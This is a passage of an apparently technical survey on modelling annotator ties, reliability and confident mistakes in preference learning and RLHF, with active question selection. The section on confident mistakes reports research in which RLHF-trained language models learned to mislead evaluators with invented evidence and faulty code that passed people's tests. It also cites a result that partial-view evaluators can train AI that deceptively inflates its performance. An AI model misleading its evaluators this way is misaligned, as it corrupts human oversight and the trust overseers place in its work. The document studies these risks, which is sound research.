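A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of labels at 32,768. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed within about two points of its starting value, with no consistent direction, until every label was a tie and both models fell to chance or below. The ties made the models much less overconfident. With no ties, the cross-entropy loss against the true probabilities was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. Both losses were worse than the 0.69 a model would score by always predicting 50%, even though both models ranked more than 92% of held-out pairs correctly. When a quarter of the labels were ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

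### Margins

Meta's margin loss for Llama 2 also uses graded answers, but it works in a different way from a soft label:

loss = −ln σ(d̂ − m).

The margin m is larger for stronger grades. In one set of values that Meta tried, m is 3 for "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for the lower grades (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Binary Preferences*). For each answer, the loss pushes the estimated gap d̂ upwards with strength σ(m − d̂), which never reaches zero. At an estimated gap of 4, a "significantly better" answer pushes the gap up with strength 0.27, whereas a soft label of 0.95 would pull it back towards 2.9.

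The bottom grade, "negligibly better/unsure", has a margin of zero, so the loss treats it as an ordinary Bradley–Terry preference. Before training has separated the two outputs' rewards, an unsure annotator's guess therefore pushes them apart with the full gradient of 0.5. The margin loss gives strong preferences more weight, but it doesn't treat unsureness as evidence that the outputs are close in quality.

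With a single fixed margin m, σ(d − m) is the same as Rao and Kupper's probability of choosing A. Their model also includes unsure answers, which reduce large gaps, but the margin loss has no term for them. Margins that vary by grade don't correspond to any model of how people answer. If σ(d − m) were the probability of each grade in favour of A, the four probabilities at a gap of 4 would add up to about 3.5, when they can't total more than 1.

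HelpSteer2's developers tried a third option, which multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, so that the grade sets how much each comparison counts. At any given gap between the two rewards, a "slightly better" answer then pushes them apart a third as hard as a "much better" one, but the loss still favors widening the gap without limit.

### Ordered thresholds

Rao and Kupper's reasoning extends to grades. The annotator still perceives the gap plus noise, but the grade now depends on which two of several thresholds the perceived gap falls between. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) describes a model of this kind, with ties as a special case.

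For example, suppose an annotator is unsure when the perceived gap is between −1 and 1, answers "slightly better" between 1 and 3, and answers "much better" above 3. The probability of each answer is the difference between two values of σ:

| Answer | d = 0 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A is much better | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| A is slightly better | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Unsure | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| B is slightly better | 0.22 | 0.04 |
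| B is much better | 0.05 | 0.01 |

One "slightly better" answer pulls the estimated gap towards 2, the middle of its range, raising a smaller estimate and lowering a larger one. A soft label works similarly, but the developer has to choose a probability for each grade. Here, training can learn the thresholds between grades from how often annotators use each grade.

Afsharrad and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They had to add a penalty on large thresholds, because once a reward model puts every training pair in the right range, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number always lowers the loss. They trained three language models on each dataset and compared their method with the heuristics. Averaging their published results over all six combinations gives:

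| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered thresholds, the same for A and B | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The thresholds did best on average, but they beat all three heuristics in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. All the experiments used one random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The soft labels and margins also depended on hand-picked values, and with better values they might have matched the thresholds.

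Thresholds have a clearer advantage when the goal is to predict the grade itself. On 448 test pairs, the reward model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. When the researchers trained a reward model with a heuristic loss and fitted thresholds afterwards, the best results were 16% and 49%. (They also report about 55% and 85% on validation data, but they used that data to choose which version of the model to keep.)

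They also found that the thresholds made errors much smaller. On RewardBench, a Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors with an average gap of 3.8 in the wrong direction, while the threshold model made 282 with an average gap of 0.5. The lower error count is good evidence of an improvement, but the smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scale of the rewards, which would shrink correct gaps as well.

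Each of these methods rests on a different reading of what the annotator meant:

| Method | What it takes the answer to mean | Where a single answer stops pushing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper or Davidson | "Unsure" means the outputs are close | 0 |
| Soft label q | A share q of people would choose A, or A has a probability q of being better | ln(q / (1 − q)) |
| Margin loss | The outputs should be at least a certain distance apart | Nowhere |
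| Scaled loss | The comparison should count for more or less | Nowhere |
| Ordered thresholds | The perceived gap fell within a certain range | The middle of the range, or nowhere for the top grade |

The annotator who clicked "slightly better" on the medical pair wasn't sure which answer was right. That click fits only the second reading of a soft label, and even then the label would pull the gap towards too small a value. Modelling an annotator like this requires a separate parameter for reliability.

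### Rewards with a mean and a spread

All of the methods so far give each output a single score, so the only way they can fit a 60/40 split is with a small gap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict two numbers for each output, a mean utility r and a spread s. The utility that an output has in any one judgement is a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The annotator chooses the output with the higher draw, so

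P(A over B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Choices alone can't separate the mean from the spread. A 60% preference for A could come from a mean gap of 0.36 with spreads of 1, or from a mean gap of 3.6 with spreads of 10. Multiplying every mean and spread by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so collecting more choices won't distinguish the two cases. Because annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ from one prompt to the next.

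Fang and colleagues solve this by adding judgements of single outputs. They set two fixed quality levels, called anchors, and label each output by whether it clears each one, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. Suppose the anchors are at −1 and 1. If an output clears the lower anchor 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time, its mean must be 0 and its spread 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, its mean is still 0 but its spread is about 4. The two probabilities are enough to solve for the mean and spread, and they prove that the estimates of both converge to the true values as data accumulates.

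In practice, the anchor labels came from AI models. Either Skywork, an existing reward model, or a DeepSeek language model scored every answer, and the researchers placed the anchors at fixed percentiles of those scores. They trained on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Without anchors, the mean-and-spread model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry, and its predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated. With anchors, the correlation weakened and accuracy on RewardBench rose. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which AI model supplied the labels.

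It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from separating the mean from the spread, because the anchor labels also contain a strong AI model's assessment of every answer, which the baselines weren't trained on. A fair comparison would train a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels. The results were weaker on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, where the MultiPref model with Skywork anchors scored 56.3% and plain Bradley–Terry scored 59.3%.

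The spread of the predicted utility was useful for choosing answers. When the researchers picked the best of several answers by a low percentile of the predicted utility instead of its mean, a separate reward model scored their picks higher. A low percentile favours answers that are reliably decent over answers that might be excellent or terrible.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with a list of probabilities, one for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability of choosing A is the probability that A's rating is higher than B's. Unlike a normal distribution, the list can represent an answer that half of annotators love and half hate. But training only on annotators' choices pushes the chosen answer's probabilities towards the top rating and the rejected answer's towards the bottom, so the resulting distribution isn't a direct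 record of annotators' doubts. To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the researchers added labels of good, normal and bad. These labels changed overall accuracy by less than one point at every model size.

Like a split vote, neither a wide spread nor two peaks can show whether annotators were unsure or confidently disagreed.

### Silence as a third response

Sometimes the unsure response is no response at all. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, studied trainers who watch an AI agent act and can praise the action, criticise it or do nothing. Earlier methods assumed that trainers only praise the best action. He and colleagues assumed that praise becomes gradually less likely, and criticism more likely, as the action gets further from the one the trainer prefers:

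P(praise) = p × c

P(criticism) = n × (1 − 0.99c)

P(silence) = 1 − P(praise) − P(criticism).

Here c measures how close the action is to the preferred one. It is 1 for the preferred action and falls towards zero along a bell curve. The trainer's habits are p, the chance of praising the preferred action, and n, the chance of criticising the worst one. The meaning of silence depends on those habits. If the curve has a width of 1, the chance of silence is:

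| Distance from the preferred action | Mostly praises (p = 0.8, n = 0.6) | Mostly criticises (p = 0.5, n = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 49% |
| 1 | 28% | 34% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |

Silence is a sign that the action was bad if it comes from the first trainer, and good if it comes from the second. The learner doesn't know p and n, so it averages over their possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the trainer's past feedback. It then picks the action the trainer most likely prefers, adjusts the width of the curve, and repeats.

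He et al. intended silence to cover confusion and actions that are neither good nor bad. But in their formula, the chance of silence either only rises or only falls as distance grows, so the model can't represent a trainer who stays silent only for middling actions. The tie models have the opposite limitation, because an unsure answer is always most likely when the gap is zero.

In the first experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. A rat appeared at one of four edges of the screen and ran to one of six points, and the dog had to learn the best point to wait at for each edge. The new method needed fewer steps, caught more rats per step and ended closer to the best policy than two alternatives (p < 0.01). One was the earlier method that assumes people praise only the best action. The other was a standard algorithm that counted praise as 1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0.

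In the second experiment, 40 students taught a system how bright they liked a lamp to be while reading, watching videos and talking. They had a button for "no feedback", so giving no feedback was an explicit answer. The new method took 6.0 steps per activity on average, compared with 8.2 for the earlier method and 14.7 for the standard algorithm. Letting people set one of the ten brightness levels themselves also took more steps than the new method, at 7.9, because they tried several similar levels before settling on one.

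These experiments are unusual in this area because real people gave the feedback, but they don't isolate the value of modelling silence. The earlier method also interpreted silence in light of the trainer's habits, so the new method's advantage probably comes mainly from allowing praise for actions that are nearly right. Measuring what silence adds would require rerunning the new method without the silent steps.

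## Annotators who lack the knowledge to judge

The tie models don't fit the annotator who compared the two medical answers, because one was much better and he couldn't tell which. The same problem arises with code that annotators can't run and claims they can't check. To represent such annotators, a learner needs both the utility gap and a number for how closely their choices follow that gap.

### The reliability parameter

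The usual way to add this number is to multiply the gap by it:

P(A) = σ(βd).

Here β is the annotator's reliability. A β of 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, a β of 0 means the annotator picks at random, and a negative β means they tend to pick the worse output.

An annotator with a β of 0.2 who faces a gap of 2 picks the better output 60% of the time. So does an annotator with a β of 1 who faces a gap of 0.4, because βd is 0.4 in both cases. More choices of the same kind can't show whether β or the gap is small. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards and crowdworkers' reliabilities together, notes more generally that multiplying every reward by some number and dividing every β by it leaves the probability of the data unchanged. The developer therefore has to fix the scale.

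Another approach assumes that the annotator sometimes reports the opposite of the right choice. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe both kinds of model in a review of earlier work. If the annotator reports faithfully with probability q, then

P(A) = qσ(d) + (1 − q)σ(−d).

With a gap of 2, an annotator with a q of 0.63 is also right 60% of the time, but the two models' predictions diverge as the gap grows. At a gap of 10, the annotator with a β of 0.2 is right 88% of the time, and the one with a q of 0.63 only 63%. The first model suits someone who often misjudges small differences but notices big ones. The second suits someone whose mistakes don't depend on the size of the gap, including someone who can't see the relevant difference at all (q = 0.5).

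The second model has much the same identification problem. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces q with a separate weight w for each comparison and shows that the probability of the recorded label is ½ + (w − ½)m, where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the reward model agrees with the label. This probability is close to ½ if the comparison is a near-tie, which brings m close to 0, or if the annotator is ignorant, which brings w close to ½.

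### What separates reliability from the gap

The most direct solution is to test annotators on questions with known answers. Suppose an annotator judges 100 medical pairs for which experts have established a gap of 2, and picks the better answer 60 times. The log odds are 0.4, so β is 0.4/2 = 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.1. When this annotator later splits 60/40 on similar pairs, the learner can infer a gap of 2. The experts must supply the size of the gap as well as the winner, because 60% would be normal even for a fully reliable annotator if the pairs were near-ties.

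Comparing several annotators can also help. If pharmacists pick the better answer 88% of the time and laypeople pick it 60% of the time on the same pairs, their log odds are 2 and 0.4, so the pharmacists are five times as reliable. But the comparison gives only the ratio of their reliability, β. If nobody on the panel can judge medical claims and everyone's β is 0.2, a learner that sets its best annotator's β to 1 will conclude that all the medical answers are about equally good.

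Developers can also set β from known expertise. Some of the methods that Hosseini and colleagues review take each annotator's reliability as given. A pharmacy degree is good evidence that someone's β is higher than a layperson's, but it doesn't show whether β is two or ten times as high.

Separate reports of confidence and preference strength make it possible to distinguish a small gap between answers from a low β. For example, an annotator might say that one answer is much better but be only 60% sure which one. If "much better" means a gap of 2, then σ(2β) = 0.6, so β is about 0.2. This works only if the stated confidence is calibrated.

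Preference strength can sometimes determine the scale by itself. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) scores each comparison by subtracting a margin for the stated strength from the reward gap and dividing the result by a scale q, so 1/q serves as β. Suppose an annotator finds A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A much better than C, with margins of 1, 1 and 3. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps and leaves (3 − 1 − 1)/q, from which q can be calculated. If the last margin were 2, the margins would cancel too, and the comparisons would contain no information about q. The proof requires margins in the right units of reward. It also requires a single q for all comparisons of answers to the same prompt, so it can't distinguish a pharmacist's judgments from a layperson's.

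### Learning who is reliable

Most preference datasets have no answer key, so several methods estimate reliability from the labels themselves. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and retraining the language model with those probabilities as weights.

Suppose the current model gives A a probability of 0.88, and an annotator's labels have been correct 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if she chose A, her label is correct with probability

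0.7 × 0.88 / (0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12) = 0.94.

If she chose B, the figure is 0.24. Her labels therefore get less weight where they contradict what the model has learned from the other annotators.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the true preference is A, B or a tie. This avoids penalising people who happened to get many ambiguous pairs. The method separates near-ties from unreliable labels, but it then drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and so discards what it has learned about the near-ties.

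Estimates of annotators' expertise are less accurate for comparisons than for other labelling tasks. *REALM* (2026) learns one expertise score per annotator without any correct answers, and tests this method on annotators whose true expertise is known. The method ranked the annotators correctly in every test. On four tasks with many possible answers, it estimated a reliable annotator's score at between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true score was 0.9. On a task with two options, it estimated the reliable annotator's score at 0.28. Preference comparisons also have only two options, so a guess is right half the time and is harder to distinguish from knowledge.

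Hosseini and colleagues allow each annotator's reliability to be negative, so the learner can invert the labels of someone who is consistently wrong. Their annotators don't need to judge the same pairs, because they all share one reward model. But reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the method can identify the correct signs only if most annotators are reliable. In simulations that met this condition, it did so about 99% of the time.

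That assumption is risky when few annotators have the relevant knowledge. Suppose a dataset contained mostly number theory questions, and seven of its ten annotators shared a misconception while the other three were number theorists. The best fit could give the number theorists negative reliability and invert their correct answers.

### Reliability that depends on the person and the question

A single β per annotator is often too simple, since a pharmacist who can judge answers about drugs may know nothing about number theory. A more flexible model lets β depend on the context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses σ(β(x)d), where x describes the annotator and β(x) is a weighted sum of the items in that description. It fixes the weight of one item at 1 to separate β from the reward. Fixing a different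 item's weight would rescale all the others, so only the relative sizes of the weights are meaningful.

They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons derived from the PRISM scores, with profiles that included age, education, religion, English fluency and familiarity with chatbots. Reliability was higher for people aged 55–64 (a weight of 0.28 relative to the baseline group) and for people somewhat familiar with language models (0.20). It was lower for people unsure whether they had used one (−0.08). Fluent English made almost no difference (0.01), which is surprising if the weights measure the ability to judge text.

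The confidence intervals on these weights are narrow, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the 55–64 group. They assume independent comparisons, but each person made about 28 on average, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The weights may also not measure reliability. The model assumes one reward function for everybody, so a group with unusual tastes will look unreliable even if its members know exactly what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues, also using PRISM, found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted how consistent people were with themselves. In PluriHarms, the topic accounted for more of the variation than the annotator did. The weights could be consistent with these findings if older participants' tastes were closer to the average but their judgement was no steadier.

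Liu, Lu and Sun also used their model to choose among a chatbot's answers, comparing the lower ends of the rewards' confidence intervals instead of the estimated rewards. A separate reward model scored these cautious choices higher than the choices based on estimates in 17 of 20 comparisons. This supports caution about uncertain rewards, but it doesn't test whether modelling annotators' reliability improved the choices, because both sets came from the same fitted model.

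The Liu model varies β with the person. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given gaps in their knowledge and biases in their judgement. Suppose annotators prefer a factually correct answer 60% of the time and a politely worded one equally often. The standard model assigns both qualities a value of 0.4. If annotators' β is 1 for politeness but only 0.2 for facts they can't check, the adjusted values are 0.4 for politeness and 2 for correctness.

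In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted preference models assigned a higher value to factuality than existing methods did. This is the intended direction, but any β below 1 would have the same effect, because dividing the gap by a number below 1 makes it bigger. Whether the new value is right depends on the estimate of β.

### The chance that a particular label is reversed

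Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate reliability for each label. They assume that the annotator first makes a choice according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that something such as a distraction may then reverse it. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of p, and the chance of a reversal is ε, then

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

This formula changes how hard a label pushes the estimated gap towards the recorded winner:

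| Chance of reversal | Model agrees with the label (p = 0.88) | Model is neutral (p = 0.5) | Model disagrees (p = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The first row is the ordinary loss. When a label contradicts the model, even a 20% chance that the label is reversed (ε = 0.2) cuts its push from 0.88 to 0.23. If the annotator can't tell the outputs apart, ε is 0.5 and the label has no influence. Above 0.5, the label counts as evidence for the other output.

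To estimate ε, Xu and colleagues use a logistic regression on the lengths of the two answers, how probable the language model finds them, and how far apart it scores them. They train this estimator and the language model in turns. In the experiments, they deliberately reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets and measured how often a small language model ranked untouched test pairs correctly:

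| Method | UltraFeedback, none reversed | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed | HH Golden, none reversed | HH Golden, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| Best of the other methods | 70.8% | 54.1% | 99.2% | 62.0% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 73.1% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

With 40% of labels reversed, the method also improved the language model's answers. On UltraFeedback, they beat the starting model's answers 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative. On HH Golden, the win rates were 78.6% and 54.1%. With no labels reversed, the method's win rates were about the same as the best alternative's. With two larger language models and 40% of labels reversed, its accuracy on UltraFeedback was also 12 to 14 points ahead.

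The results are impressive, but the problem suits the method. A logistic rule chose which labels to reverse, and the estimator was also a logistic rule. The estimated reversal probabilities had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the answers, so the estimator mainly had to learn that the labels on long pairs were wrong. The text contains no comparable sign that an annotator doesn't know number theory. The gains are small in the columns with no added reversals, which are closer to ordinary use.

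The formula also gives the same probability if we replace p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε, so the data fit equally well if the model has every preference backwards and nearly every label is wrong. To avoid this reversed solution, Xu and colleagues rely on the language model learning the general pattern before it fits the errors. They first train the estimator on what the language model has learned by that point. Without this warm-up, accuracy on HH Golden with 20% of labels reversed fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

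### What the annotator thinks the AI did

A reliability parameter describes how often an annotator is wrong, but not why. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling the mistaken belief. People approved of the hovering robot hand because they thought it was grasping the ball, and a learner that modelled this belief could credit their approval to grasping.

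They describe behaviour as a list of features, each with a strength and a worth:

true value = sum of (actual strength × worth)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × worth).

Suppose grasping the ball is worth 2, and the evaluator believes with strength 0.9 that the hovering hand has grasped it. The feedback is then 1.8, and a standard learner would assign that value to hovering. A learner that is given the strength of the belief would divide 1.8 by 0.9 and find that grasping is worth 2. It would assign hovering a value of 0, because the hand did not actually grasp the ball.

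With more features, the feedback may not be enough to determine the value of each one. If the evaluator always believes that a hand that grasps the ball also moves smoothly, a score of 2 could mean that grasping is worth 2 and smoothness nothing, or that each is worth 1. One clip where the evaluator sees a smooth movement and no grasp would distinguish the two possibilities. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

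The proof assumes that the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs and the real features of the behaviour, and that the feedback consists of exact scores instead of choices. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model human beliefs precisely. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and extends earlier work by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024). That paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved that under certain conditions, evaluators with a partial view are guaranteed to train an AI system that deceptively inflates its performance, takes wasteful steps to make a good impression, or both.

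Annotators' beliefs about what an AI system will be able to do can also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who overestimates the car's skill may therefore prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge.

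They tested this with 15 pairs of driving videos, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Some participants first watched the car drive well, others watched it crash, and a control group watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, meaning a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

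Dandekar and colleagues analysed only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about, so the comparison could be somewhat biased despite the random assignment. But if the effect is real, it occurs even in these confident answers, and a method that relies on detecting unsureness would miss it.

### Confident mistakes

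An annotator who is systematically wrong and sure of it gives the same signals as one who is right. The drift-diffusion model makes this concrete for a pair with a true gap of 2:

| | Knows the subject (drift of 1) | Can barely tell (drift of 0.2) | Confidently wrong (drift of −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better output | 88% | 60% | 12% |
| Gives the same answer again | 79% | 52% | 79% |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
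| Stated confidence | High | Low | High |

The first and third annotators differ only in the top row, which the learner can't observe without knowing the right answer. Another annotator with the same misconception would agree with the third as often as two experts agree with each other. In the formula, a β of −1 with a gap of 2 gives the same result as a β of 1 with a gap of −2.

Training can make such mistakes more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to judge answers about long passages within three minutes, and 10 students to judge programs within ten. After RLHF, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more correct. With a reward model built for the passage questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Their overall error rate on these questions,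 which had two options, rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. For programs, the error rate rose from 31% to 46%.

The language models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the rates may differ in other settings. But the mechanism is general, because a reward model trained on people's judgements reproduces their mistakes, and optimisation favours outputs that exploit those mistakes.

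Wen and colleagues also found that evaluators became more confident in their wrong approvals, but they warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities. Evaluators judging programs at 100% confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. At 75% they earned $4 or $2, and at 50% they always earned $2. Anyone with better than a one-in-six chance of being right would therefore expect to earn most by claiming certainty. The finding that errors increased doesn't depend on these ratings.

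The proposed remedies all use information beyond the annotator's own signals. Adding more annotators works if most are right and their mistakes are independent. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. At the 41.5% accuracy in the passage study, a majority of five would be right only 34% of the time, so voting would make the labels worse. Inverting unreliable labels has the same weakness, because it needs a reliable majority to identify the annotators who are wrong.

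Check questions can expose a confident mistake if somebody knows the answers and the questions cover the same misconception. An annotator who passes 100 questions about drug doses may still be wrong about drug interactions. Modelling annotators' beliefs can correct the mistake without a reliable majority, but it requires an accurate account of what they misunderstood. Other proposals are to ask only questions annotators can answer easily, give them an AI assistant, or send the questions to better-informed judges. Asking only easy questions leaves the hard ones unanswered, and an assistant could share the annotator's misconception or introduce its own.

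It might also be possible to look for signs in the AI system instead of the annotator. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a language model's internal activity, but it did no better than chance on misleading outputs from ordinary RLHF. The same detector had been almost perfect at recognising a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

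## Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Asking only easy questions would avoid many of annotators' mistakes, but some easy questions teach the learner nothing. For example, everyone would choose a good poem over a page of gibberish. In active learning, the learner picks the questions, usually by estimating how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty about the reward. This estimate can be high for a question just because nobody can answer it reliably.

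### Information gain

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. It is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the possible answers, where p is each answer's probability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. When the gap is 2, an annotator picks the better output 88% of the time, so the answer has an entropy of 0.53 bits. The value of a question is then

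information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if the learner knew the reward.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes the first term as the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second as the person's own uncertainty when answering. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the reward exactly.

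Suppose the learner gives equal odds to a gap of +2 and a gap of −2. It predicts a 50/50 answer, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If it knew the gap, the entropy would be 0.53 bits, so a forced choice yields 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits of information about the gap. Now suppose the learner is sure that the gap is 0. It again predicts a 50/50 answer, but the entropy given the gap is also 1 bit, so the question yields 0 bits.

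Simpler selection rules use only the first term. *CoAct* (2026), a study of active learning for language models, includes one such rule as a baseline. The rule picks the pairs whose winner is least certain under the Bradley–Terry model, which are those with an estimated gap closest to zero. It gives both pairs in the example the same priority. As the estimates improve, more of the pairs it picks will be true near-ties.

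Information gain also depends on who answers. If the annotator's reliability is 0.2 instead of 1, the gain falls from 0.47 bits to 0.028. For the medical answers, matching the information from one pharmacist would therefore take at least 17 laypeople.

### When an unsure option adds information

An "unsure" button can raise or lower the value of a question, depending on which answers it replaces. The table gives the information gain in bits for a forced choice and for the two standard models of ties, Rao and Kupper's (with threshold η = 1) and Davidson's (with weight ν = 1).

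| What the learner believes about the gap | Forced choice | Rao–Kupper annotator | Davidson annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2, with equal odds | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0 or 2, with equal odds | 0.129 | 0.173 | 0.099 |
| Certainly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, an annotator who is forced to choose picks A with probability 0.5 if the gap is 0 and 0.88 if it is 2. The learner therefore predicts A with probability 0.69, which has an entropy of 0.893 bits. If the learner knew the gap, the entropy would average 0.764 bits, which is 0.129 bits lower.

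The Rao–Kupper annotator is unsure 46% of the time at a gap of 0 and 22% of the time at a gap of 2. Knowing whether the annotator is unsure provides 0.047 bits of information, and their choices provide another 0.126 bits. Although the annotator makes about a third fewer choices than under forced choice, those choices provide almost as much information because they are more accurate.

The Davidson annotator is unsure 33% of the time at a gap of 0 and 24% of the time at a gap of 2. Because these rates are similar, knowing whether the annotator is unsure provides only 0.007 bits. The remaining choices are no more accurate than forced ones, and there are 29% fewer of them, so they provide 0.092 bits. In total, the annotator provides less information with the unsure button than without it.

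An unsure option has a clearer advantage when the learner wants to know the size of a gap but not its direction. Suppose the gap between two outputs is either 0 or 2, and if it is 2, the learner has no idea which output is better. The learner then predicts 50/50 odds for a forced choice in both cases, so a single answer gives no information about the size. With an unsure option, one answer gives 0.047 bits from the Rao–Kupper annotator and 0.007 bits from the Davidson annotator.

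### Choosing questions people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. The ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot asks the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, a correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the owner can't tell the two apart.

Asking about 2.5 versus 7.5 divides the possibilities at the same point. Suppose each metre per second away from the ideal lowers the owner's utility by 1 unit. The question about 4.9 and 5.1 then yields 0.007 bits, while the question about 2.5 and 7.5 yields 0.74, about a hundred times as much. Either question would yield 1 bit if the owner never made a mistake.

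The question about 4.9 and 5.1 is the kind that volume removal, a popular method at the time, tends to select. For a pair of options, volume removal looks for the question with the highest value of

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²,

where P(A) and P(B) are the predicted probabilities of the two answers. The score peaks at 0.5 when the prediction is 50/50, whatever the reason. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing a person the same clip twice gets the highest possible score. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because its search usually settled on some other question before finding that one.

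Information gain learned users' preferences faster than volume removal in all four simulated tasks, which included driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. Each task was tested with 100 simulated users who had random preferences, and the result held with or without an "About Equal" option. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions did.

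They then tested both methods on people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method and in random order, without knowing which method produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

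This is good evidence against volume removal, but it doesn't show that people benefit from an unsure button, because every question in the user study was a forced choice. The evidence for the button comes from the simulations. When the learner used "About Equal" answers instead of ignoring them, it learned faster in three of the four tasks, with very little difference in the fourth. It also did better with the button than with forced choices when it had to work out each user's threshold. However, the simulated users followed the Rao–Kupper model, which favours the button.

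Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. If each question carries a penalty measured in bits, the learner should stop as soon as no remaining question is expected to provide more information than its penalty. Continuing in the hope of a better question won't help, because on average earlier answers can only reduce the information that later ones add. The difficulty for a dataset builder is deciding how many bits a minute of an annotator's time is worth.

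Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, tested an unsure button on people. They assume that people can recognise a difficult comparison. Their algorithm, CLAUS, treats an unsure answer as a sign that two options differ in cost by less than some amount ε, which varies from person to person. Each hypothesis pairs a possible set of preferences with a possible ε. The algorithm chooses questions that separate hypotheses with different preferences, and doesn't ask questions just to learn ε for its own sake.

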